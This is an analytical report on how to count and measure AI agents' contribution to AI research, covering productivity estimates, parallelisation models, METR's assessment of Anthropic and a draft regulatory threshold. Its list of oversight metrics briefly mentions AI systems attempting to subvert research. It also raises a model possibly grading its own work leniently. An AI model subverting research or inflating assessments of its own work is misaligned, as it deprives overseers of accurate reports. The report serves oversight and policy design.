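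Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One likely difficulty in building better tests is that timing skilled people on week-long tasks takes weeks of their work.

### The cost of steering and checking

Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and accept 46% of the results. The agents have done 460 tasks, which would have taken a person 1,380 hours. This estimate adjusts only for the success rate, so it doesn't subtract the time people spend on the agents.

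For each success, a researcher spends half an hour briefing the agent, answering its questions and reading the result. Each failure takes 45 minutes, because the researcher also has to work out what is wrong. Although the time spent on each task is fairly modest, it adds up to 230 hours for the successes and 405 for the failures, which reduces the saving by nearly half, to 745 hours.

The 1,000 tasks represent 375 human workdays. The accepted tasks represent 173, and the researchers have saved 93. A company could describe the same work with any of these numbers, and the largest is about four times the smallest. *AI 2027* happens to apply the same ratio when it discounts 200,000 copies to 50,000 coders, but for a much more capable system.

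The table shows the hours saved under other assumptions, at both the March and the October success rates.

| Human time per success | Human time per failure | Hours saved at 23% | Hours saved at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 440 | 1,130 |
| 30 minutes | 45 minutes | about 0 | 745 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | −310 | 380 |
| 30 minutes | 2 hours | −965 | 70 |

With the figures in the second row, agents would have saved no time in March, so the entire gain comes from the doubling of the success rate. A quality factor that doubled with the success rate would not reflect this. In practice, researchers who were losing time would delegate less or choose easier tasks, which would raise the measured success rate.

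The last row shows that if a researcher needs two hours to discover that a result is wrong, delegation barely saves any time, even at the October rate. A simple automatic test that catches most failures early could therefore save more human time than a better model.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every task that an agent didn't finish alone as a failure. If researchers rescued 200 of those 540 tasks by spending an hour on each, the saving would rise from 745 hours to 1,295. OpenAI's finding about interventions suggests that such rescues are common, at least on longer tasks.

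This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that every accepted result is correct. If 5% of the accepted tasks contained an error that later took a day to fix, the repairs would take 184 hours, or a quarter of the original saving. The Rundown AI gives an example from mathematics. OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

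Researchers' own estimates of how much time they save are unreliable, though they are easier to collect than timings. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. The same caution applies to OpenAI's survey on trading headcount for agents. That survey also found that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents.

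### Choosing the human yardstick

In the example, each task takes "a person" three hours, but the person's skill and experience aren't specified. METR's time-horizon study used skilled people who knew the field but had no context for the specific task, like a contractor on the first day of a job. An engineer who wrote the code might finish a three-hour task in one hour.

That engineer would need only 460 hours to do the 460 accepted tasks. Steering and checking the agents takes 635 hours, so the engineer loses 175 hours by delegating, while the newcomer saved 745. The loss would be smaller if the engineer also checked the work faster, as experts often can. Still, the choice of human can determine whether the agents save time.

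The headcount also depends on which kind of worker is used as the unit. Suppose the best engineer at a company does as much in a day as the median researcher does in two days and an intern does in six. Agents that did 600 intern-days of work each day could be described as equivalent to 600 interns, 200 median researchers or 100 of the best engineers. Anyone who publishes a headcount needs to say which unit it uses, because readers who see "researchers" will probably picture someone more capable than an intern.

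OpenAI uses the word "intern" in yet another sense. By its definition, an automated research intern can do clearly specified research work while people direct it, and some of that work would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The company announced in September that it had reached this goal. The automated researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision (Fortune, 2026).

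The two labels therefore differ mainly in how much direction the system needs, and neither specifies an amount of work. The intern definition also doesn't give a success rate, so a system that completed a three-day task one time in five could arguably meet it, though few employers would keep a human intern with that record. OpenAI's definition gives no basis for counting each running copy as one intern.

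### Whether many weak workers can replace a strong one

Converting 600 interns into 100 top engineers assumes that enough weaker workers can do anything a stronger one can. This is reasonable for work that divides into independent parts and is easy to check. For example, 100 training runs can be watched separately, so ten agents can watch as many as one agent that is ten times as fast.

Repeated attempts can also compensate for a low success rate. If each attempt at a coding task has an independent 25% chance of success, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of eight attempts will succeed. With a reliable automatic test to identify the working version, eight weak agents are about as good as one agent with a 90% success rate, though they use more computing power.

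Without such a test, someone has to read the attempts. At a 25% success rate, a researcher who checks them one by one will see three failures for each success on average. With the times in the example, that takes two and three quarter hours, hardly less than the three hours the task would take by hand.

Copies of one model also tend to fail at the same tasks, because they share weights. A 25% success rate could mean the model has a one-in-four chance at every task, or that it always solves a quarter of the tasks and never the rest. Extra attempts help a great deal in the first case but not at all in the second. Most real work probably falls somewhere between the two, and a single average success rate doesn't show where.

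Adding weaker workers helps least when a single judgement sets the direction for everyone else. For example, a company may have to decide which of ten ideas gets a month of its computing power, and it can't test that decision without using much of that power. A thousand agents could each propose a plan, but recognising the best one requires the judgement they lack. A vote among them would help only if their errors were largely independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model.

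The strongest reply is that if agents can test all ten ideas on a small scale, the company doesn't need good judgement about which to pursue. That works when small experiments predict the results of large ones, and it makes research depend less on labour and more on computing power. Even then, each additional worker usually adds less as the number of workers grows.

OpenAI's researchers found their agents weakest at judgement. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they also said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the limits of one model may not apply to the next.

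### Why one quality factor isn't enough

A single quality factor averages success rates across kinds of work that can't replace each other. OpenAI's success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code give a factor of 0.52 as a simple average. If a team needs 160 hours of successful work and agents can retry failed tasks until they succeed, this factor implies that the agents must attempt 308 hours of work.

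If the team needs 80 hours of each kind, the agents have to attempt 421 hours, 320 of them on inference code. If it needs 150 hours of monitoring and 10 of code, they have to attempt only 230. The factor depends on both the agents and the mix of work, so a company can't carry it over to another team or to a later year. It is also useless for any task the agents can never finish.

The share of the job that agents can do therefore has to be measured separately from the quality of their work. Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude automates. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad prompt while people supervise. The index weights tasks by the human working time they involve.

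IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

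The breakdown by task improves on a headcount because it shows where AI labour goes. But one company's model both gathered the evidence and graded it, and if it was consistently lenient towards its own work, many tasks could have moved from "collaborates" to "leads". The index also measures what Claude does now, which may be less than it could do.

Multiplying a workforce by 26% would misuse the index. A company might have 1,000 human researchers and agents that can do 26% of the job but contribute nothing to the rest. If the agents were equal to 10,000 researchers on those tasks, they could still take over the work of only 260 people. Their remaining capacity would be useful only if the company had more work of the same kind. Multiplying 10,000 by 26% gives 2,600, which is ten times too many.

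Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues in a post on Anthropic's reported gains that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise a team's code output only up to a limit.

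## Turning a workforce figure into a speed of research

Kwa's limit applies because agents speed up only part of a team's work. But even if agents could do every task, a million extra workers would not make research a million times faster. Some steps have to wait for others, workers duplicate each other's efforts, and most ideas have to be tested in experiments, which need chips that extra workers don't supply.

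### The parallelisation penalty

Forecasters usually describe the effect of adding workers with a power law:

**effective labour = speed × copies^λ**

Speed is the serial speed of each copy relative to a human, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, a hundred workers do a hundred times the work of one. Below 1, each new worker adds less than the one before, and this loss is called the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 0.5, a company needs four times the workers to get twice the labour. Speed has no such penalty, because a team that runs twice as fast also finishes its discussions and handovers in half the time.

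Because of the penalty, workforces with the same total hours can differ in effective labour. A million workers at human speed do the same amount of work as 33,333 workers at 30 times human speed, but the faster group supplies 30^(1−λ) times as much effective labour. The table gives effective labour in units of one person working alone.

| λ | 1,000,000 at human speed | 33,333 at 30 times human speed | Advantage of the faster group |
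|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 0.8 | 63,000 | 125,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 5,500 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 63 | 680 | 10.8 |

The middle columns are reliable only if one value of λ holds from one worker to a million, which is doubtful. For the last column, λ has to be constant only between 33,333 and a million workers.

Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI research. Forecasters have used 0.4 as about the lowest plausible value, apparently based on studies of software engineering. At 0.4, fifty times as many workers would make research about five times as fast.

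The penalty also affects how a company should set up its chips. Dean's hardware could run 4,000 very fast copies or 200,000 slower ones. The 4,000 produce only a fifteenth as much text in total, but at λ = 0.3 they are worth slightly more.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the power law overstates what very large workforces can do, because it implies that enough workers will produce any speed of progress, however small λ is. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

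He therefore adds a ceiling, set by what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. Effective research input is either the workforce or the amount that current tools can absorb, whichever is smaller, so agents above the ceiling add nothing. Software for coordinating teams of agents raises the ceiling, and so would a simulator accurate enough to test many factory changes at once.

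Whether automated research keeps accelerating then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording when the extra agents start to duplicate or interfere with each other's work.

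### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model may have a lower λ than people, because they probably share ideas as well as weaknesses. A thousand automated research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over. Trammell calls the lack of diversity among today's copies a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

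Trammell also argues in reply that a company can alter a neural network far more easily than a person, so training copies differently should eventually make a team of agents more varied than a human one. Agents also have advantages in coordination. A new copy can start with everything in another copy's context, which saves the months a new employee spends learning the job, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

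Both effects are real, and they push λ in opposite directions. Diversity probably matters more than coordination when agents are choosing what to study, and less when they are carrying out a plan. So a value of λ measured on large software projects could be much too high for a group of agents looking for new ideas.

### Computing power for experiments

Research also needs computing power to test ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a simple model of this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

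**algorithmic progress = (serial labour)^0.55 × (experiment computing)^0.45**

Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. If labour and computing both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by 46%. Greenblatt then attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which extra labour doesn't speed up. With experiment computing held fixed, this gives

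**overall speed-up = ⅔ × (serial labour multiplier)^0.55 + ⅓**

A company with 1,000 researchers might add a million agents, each as good and as fast as one of them. At λ = 0.5, this workforce, 1,001 times as large, would supply about 32 times the effective labour. Algorithmic progress would be about 6.7 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole about 4.8 times as fast. The 32-fold increase in labour is already at the edge of the model's range, because Greenblatt trusts the model only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

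The form of the function matters even more than the exponents. In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for scarce computing. If labour is a poorer substitute for computing, scarce computing limits how much extra labour can speed up research. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 for inputs that can't replace each other at all. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and computing, unlimited labour would only double the pace of research.

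Estimates of the elasticity differ widely. One analysis used staffing, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages and the companies shifted heavily towards it, which implied an elasticity of about 2.6. But leading models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive. When the analysts counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, the elasticity was −0.1, which is impossible in theory but within statistical error of zero. The same data therefore suggest that labour can replace computing easily or not at all, depending on which measure is used.

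The analysts lean towards the version based on near-frontier experiments, but not strongly. They had to assume that research computing was a fixed multiple of training computing at every company in every year. Their data also don't distinguish between kinds of labour. A company in 2020 could hire more people but not people who thought thirty times as fast, so the data can't show whether faster or more talented workers would replace computing where additional workers don't.

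People who run the experiments also expect computing power to be the main limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The researchers estimated that 900 times the labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

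In March 2024 interviews with five researchers whom the interviewers already knew, most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much more AI copies could get out of the same chips by catching subtle mistakes, stopping failing runs early and choosing experiments more carefully. Some thought this would help a great deal, while others thought people already did it well. Small experiments would gain the most, because writing the code takes much of the effort, but some techniques work only in large models, so a small test can mislead.

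Greenblatt's model gives an overall speed-up of 11 times for the same scenario at λ = 0.5, or about 3 times if labour has an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.55. Both figures fall within the researchers' range, though the model is meant for far smaller increases in labour than 900 times.

### The slow corporation

Greenblatt has also argued for a large speed-up without choosing a production function, by comparing three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp can use the same total amount of computing power but has a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody more able than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp differs in the other direction, with fifty times NormalCorp's time, fifty times its staff and only world-class researchers. It represents a company with 200,000 automated researchers, each as good as the best human and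 fifty times as fast.

Most people expect SlowCorp to do badly, because it gets about a week for every year NormalCorp gets and has fewer and weaker people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much algorithmic progress as SlowCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also bring at least a tenfold gain, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects the first step to matter greatly and the second hardly at all has to explain why returns to labour run out at exactly the speed and number of today's researchers. Aliens who thought fifty times more slowly than humans could argue in the same way that human speed would be useless to their companies, and they would be wrong.

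Critics answered that today's companies have adapted to the staff and chips they have, so they are not at a random point on the scale. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher and no established way to use them. It could not finish a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. A SlowCorp that had developed under those conditions would have automated its experiments and made its training runs far more parallel, so it would lose much less. Its failure in the thought experiment may therefore come from the sudden change rather than the shortage of labour.

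This weakens the argument, but AutomatedCorp could adapt too. It would start with methods designed for slow, scarce researchers, so its first months may understate what its workforce can eventually do. The comparison is useful mainly as evidence against confident claims that limited computing would hold the speed-up to almost nothing. It does little to show whether the speed-up would be closer to tenfold or twentyfold.

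Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* gives a much smaller figure for full automation. With Tom Davidson's quick best guesses, algorithmic progress becomes 3.3 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole becomes only 2.1 times as fast because he attributes half of it to computing. Much of the difference arises because Greenblatt's twentyfold gain is the effect of suddenly having a huge workforce, while Davidson's calculator measures the pace a company can sustain. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a one-time increase in labour speeds up progress only temporarily. The sustained pace depends on how fast the automated workforce keeps growing and improving. The calculator also leaves out the case in which AI improves AI quickly enough for progress to accelerate without limit.

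### The dispute over Anthropic's fourfold gain

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported in the first half of 2026 a fourfold productivity gain based on a staff survey. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which, taken literally, means a fortyfold gain.

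Greenblatt disputed both numbers. In his model, doubling the pace of progress would take a serial speed-up of about 5.3, and the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. A fortyfold speed-up would make progress more than five times as fast. Forty would be right only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25, which is below even the 0.3 he considers somewhat plausible.

He also doubted that staff were working four times as fast. He defines serial labour acceleration as the factor by which every employee would have to speed up at everything, including meetings and thinking, for a company to be indifferent between that speedup and keeping its AI. He estimated this at about 1.55 for Anthropic, and wrote that a true value of 4 would cut his median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3.

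The survey may have measured something other than how much AI speeds up research. An employee might answer that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it easy. Or the employee might be picturing a team four times as large, which would speed up research less than fourfold (twofold at λ = 0.5).

That second reading could reconcile the two sides. If λ were about 0.45, which is an ordinary value, a workforce forty times as large would produce the 5.3-fold serial acceleration that Greenblatt requires. Neither Anthropic nor Greenblatt proposes this, and Anthropic gave too little detail about the survey for outsiders to check it.

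Better questions would help, such as METR's (2026) separate questions about speed and about the value of what people produce. Greenblatt would rather ask a few employees who understand the definitions than a large unbiased sample. Counts of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

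According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models by November. An outside estimate of how fast the company's models were improving also existed by then.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

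METR's assessment starts from results instead of labour. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest models was about 1.7.

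Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation for the drop is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the acceleration would not be exaggerated.

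METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, an 80% share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

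Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted key evidence such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the dispute over computing power for experiments, but the analysis behind it was redacted. Bot Mutiny also reports that one METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

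The redactions also concealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to METR's. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version of that report, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

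*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers one rival explanation for the share that METR credits to AI. It points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, so their jump in late 2025 could be the same one-off gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving later. Epoch AI found a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for others, so a gain of this size from a new training method has a precedent. METR thinks AI played a smaller part in late 2025 than it does now, so reasoning training could account for some of the jump, but the evidence that would settle how much is not public.

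Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have good reason to give them more computing for experiments, which is separate from the training computing that METR ruled out. Allowing for this extra computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to go 2.5 times as fast. On Greenblatt's exponents, labour alone would have to rise 5.3-fold to achieve that, but a 2.5-fold rise is enough if experiment computing rises by the same factor. The argument depends on how much Anthropic actually increased its experiment computing, which a shortage of chips may have limited.

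### From speed back to headcount

The calculation can be run backwards from METR's estimate to find how much labour would produce the observed speed. The table uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that computing for experiments stayed on its old trend and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace compared with before | Labour exponent 0.7 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.3 |
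|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 7.2 | 12 | 100 |

The entries are multiples of serial labour. Greenblatt finds all three exponents at least somewhat plausible, and none of the three speeds would surprise METR, so effective labour at Anthropic could have grown by anything from 1.7 to 100 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, does a similar calculation and gets a labour gain of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, so sustaining the pace takes more labour than reaching it did. That is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, and much nearer to Greenblatt's 5.3 than to the fortyfold gain implied by Anthropic's earlier statement, though informal reports and the earlier survey may not measure the same thing.

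Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, not like each researcher becoming a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a gain however many people it hired.

Converting serial labour into a number of workers adds another wide range. If Anthropic had obtained the 5.3-fold gain purely by adding workers at human speed, it would have needed 8 times its staff at λ = 0.8, 28 times at λ = 0.5 and 260 times at λ = 0.3. Agents also differ from staff in speed and quality, so even a perfect measurement of research speed would be very weak evidence of how many agents were running.

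Agent counts are no better at predicting speed. *AI 2027* pairs 200,000 copies and a fourfold gain in algorithmic progress with an overall speed-up of about twofold in March 2027. METR found about the same overall speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026, when its latest published count was about 30,000 agents. Anthropic had about a seventh of the scenario's agents, and they were probably slower and less capable. The scenario's forecasters may have underestimated what each agent adds, or the speed-up METR measured may include gains that didn't come from agents.

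An increase in the count is more informative if the other terms stay fixed. At λ = 0.5 and a labour exponent of 0.55, doubling the number of agents speeds up algorithmic progress by 21%, while doubling their speed speeds it up by 46%. These figures assume that agents make up the entire workforce, and the effect is smaller when people do some of the work. On the same assumptions about λ and the labour exponent, OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, even if each agent-workday were as good as a researcher's.

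The power law's result also depends on what counts as one agent. Suppose a company relabels every team of ten agents as a single agent that works ten times as fast. The work is the same, but at λ = 0.5 the formula gives 3.2 times as much effective labour, because it no longer applies a penalty within each team. The number of copies has to be the number of streams of work that run side by side, and the speed has to be the rate at which one stream completes steps that depend on each other.

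## Writing a threshold that relabelling agents cannot move

A government that wanted early warning of automated AI research could require companies to notify it once their agents did the work of 10,000 researchers. Unless the law also specified how to count, a company could truthfully report the same workforce as above or below that threshold.

### One workforce, eight counts

Brackwell, a fictional AI company, has 30,000 agents running on an ordinary working day. Subagents make up 60% of them, which leaves 12,000 top-level agents that people or scripts started directly. The agents are active 20% of the time and spend the rest waiting. Each day Brackwell accepts 20,000 pieces of their work, each of which would take a skilled person three hours. Its staff spend a combined 500 workdays each day steering the agents and checking the results.

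| Counting rule | Result | Reaches 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Every running agent | 30,000 | Yes |
| Agent-workdays per day, active time only | 18,000 | Yes |
| Top-level agents | 12,000 | Yes |
| Running agents, at the *AI 2027* rate of four to a coder | 7,500 | No |
| Agent-workdays per day, with each parent and its subagents logged as one agent | 7,200 | No |
| Accepted work, less steering | 7,000 | No |
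| Agents active at a given moment | 6,000 | No |
| Accepted work, less steering, timed against an engineer who knows the code | 2,000 | No |

The agents' 144,000 active hours a day equal 18,000 agent-workdays. The figure of 7,200 assumes that each team, like each agent, is active 20% of the time. The 20,000 accepted tasks represent 60,000 human hours, or 7,500 workdays, and subtracting 500 for steering leaves 7,000. In the last row, an engineer who knows the code needs one hour per task instead of three.

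The highest count is 15 times the lowest, and Brackwell could change some of the counts in an afternoon. Putting each group of four top-level agents under a new parent agent would cut the number of top-level agents from 12,000 to 3,000, well below the trigger, and raise the number of running agents to 33,000. Only the two counts of accepted work stay the same when agents are split. Those two differ because they compare the work with that of different people.

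### What the trigger should detect

A trigger could signal that a company has a large AI workforce, that its research has sped up, or that people are losing control of the research. Most published definitions suit only one of these purposes.

*AI 2027* describes its superhuman coder as a workforce. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run thirty agents for each of its research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the tasks include implementing experiments but not choosing them, and must cover every human researcher's area of expertise.

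Some of this wording would work well in a law. "Could run" means that a company can't escape the definition by leaving its agents switched off, and measuring speed by finished tasks means that agents don't count as faster just because they write faster. The speed requirement matters a lot for Brackwell, whose agents use 7.2 hours of active time per accepted three-hour task. Even if the subagents in each team work in parallel, that is roughly a person's speed, so Brackwell's 30,000 agents are far from being superhuman coders.

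Whether a model meets the rest of the definition can change for reasons unrelated to AI. A company with 1,000 research engineers needs to be able to run 30,000 agents, but if it lays off 700 of them, it needs only 9,000. If it doubles its chips, 5% of its computing can run twice as many agents, so buying chips could make the same model count as a superhuman coder. Logging every two agents as one halves the number of agents counted. None of this matters much for forecasting, which is the definition's purpose.

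The AI Futures Project has since adopted a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which it describes as full automation of coding. Full automation is harder to reach by relabelling, but a warning at that point may come too late. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because the report's argument did not consider that AI could substantially accelerate research before full automation.

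A trigger could instead measure acceleration directly and ignore the workforce, but estimates of acceleration are imprecise. A trigger at twice the former pace would fall in the middle of METR's range for Anthropic, which is 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimates also describe a period that began about a year before METR published them.

Anthropic and METR have already disagreed over such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a great deal of other confidential data, so better access alone doesn't settle whether a company has crossed a loosely worded threshold.

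### Measures that leave out the number of agents

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, none of which counts agents. Five come from experiments, such as comparing human teams, AI teams and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Two come from staff surveys. The others come from company records and include the time researchers spend on each activity, defects in AI-generated work, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and the actions agents may take without approval. The only headcount is of human researchers, which is included because a fall could indicate automation.

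Two of the metrics would be especially useful for checking a labour figure, because relabelling agents does not change them. One is the distribution of computing across research activities, which should shift towards running agents as they take over more work. The other is capital share, the percentage of all AI research and development spending that goes to computing.

Both metrics can still mislead. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 90%. If salaries double, the share falls to 82%, even though the agents do the same work. Buying more chips for training raises the share, even if no agent uses them. Chan and colleagues say that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend combining metrics. Neither metric converts into a number of researchers, so a law with a trigger at 10,000 researchers would need another measure.

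Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than 60 AI research tasks modelled on the US government's database of occupations. The scale rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does "large chunks under close human direction", and at level 4 it leads the task.

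Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%, so at least 64% of the work was at level 3, where Claude collaborated but did not lead. If the law set a trigger at 50% of work led by AI, a grader lenient enough to count all the level 3 work as led by AI could raise the index from 26% to more than 90%, well past the trigger, without any change in the work.

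Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective. It also expects some tasks to disappear, since agents may not need to write each other memos. It warns that AI systems may eventually do research in ways that don't resemble the human process. A share of work also doesn't measure the total amount of work. Agents that lead 26% of the research at a company of 100 people do much less than agents that lead 26% at a company of 5,000.

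A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raises a more basic objection to measuring the fraction of work that AI does. AI changes which work a company does, so the fraction can rise just because the company has added tasks it would never have paid people to do. Measuring the amount of work has the same problem, and fixing the list of tasks in advance only partly solves it.

If the purpose is to protect human control, Apollo Research's proposals fit better than any measure of labour. Besides proposing that flaws be planted in agents' work, Pistillo and colleagues would have companies report how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. They would also have each company list the decisions it reserves for people, and test whether those people reject deliberately flawed proposals. Such tests have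 precedents. US airport screeners see fictitious weapons projected onto live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

Dividing the same work among more agents would barely affect these measures. But a company could pass every test with 10,000 researcher-equivalents or fail with 100, so the measures should supplement a labour trigger.

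OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to do tasks. These limits don't depend on the number of agents. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later training that loss doesn't capture. Any limit on a single number creates a similar incentive. For example, a trigger based on the number of agents would encourage companies to run fewer, larger ones.

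### A draft rule

The rule below is for a trigger meant to detect a large AI research workforce.

1. Each month, the company reports how much research its agents did, in workdays of a skilled outside researcher, divided by the number of working days in the month.
2. It counts only results that someone accepted and used, and subtracts the time staff spent directing, checking and repairing the agents' work.
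3. The human times come from a basket of research tasks that outside researchers have timed.
4. Independent evaluators make a second estimate from the computing the agents used.
5. The company publishes the number of agents by a fixed counting rule, but this number has no effect on the trigger.
6. The two estimates form a range. If the top reaches 10,000, the evaluators inspect the company. If the bottom reaches 10,000, all the law's obligations apply.

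No government or company has proposed or tried this rule. Some of its parts adapt published ideas, which are credited below. The combination, the two-stage trigger, the tests and all the numbers for Brackwell are original to this report.

#### The basket and the human yardstick

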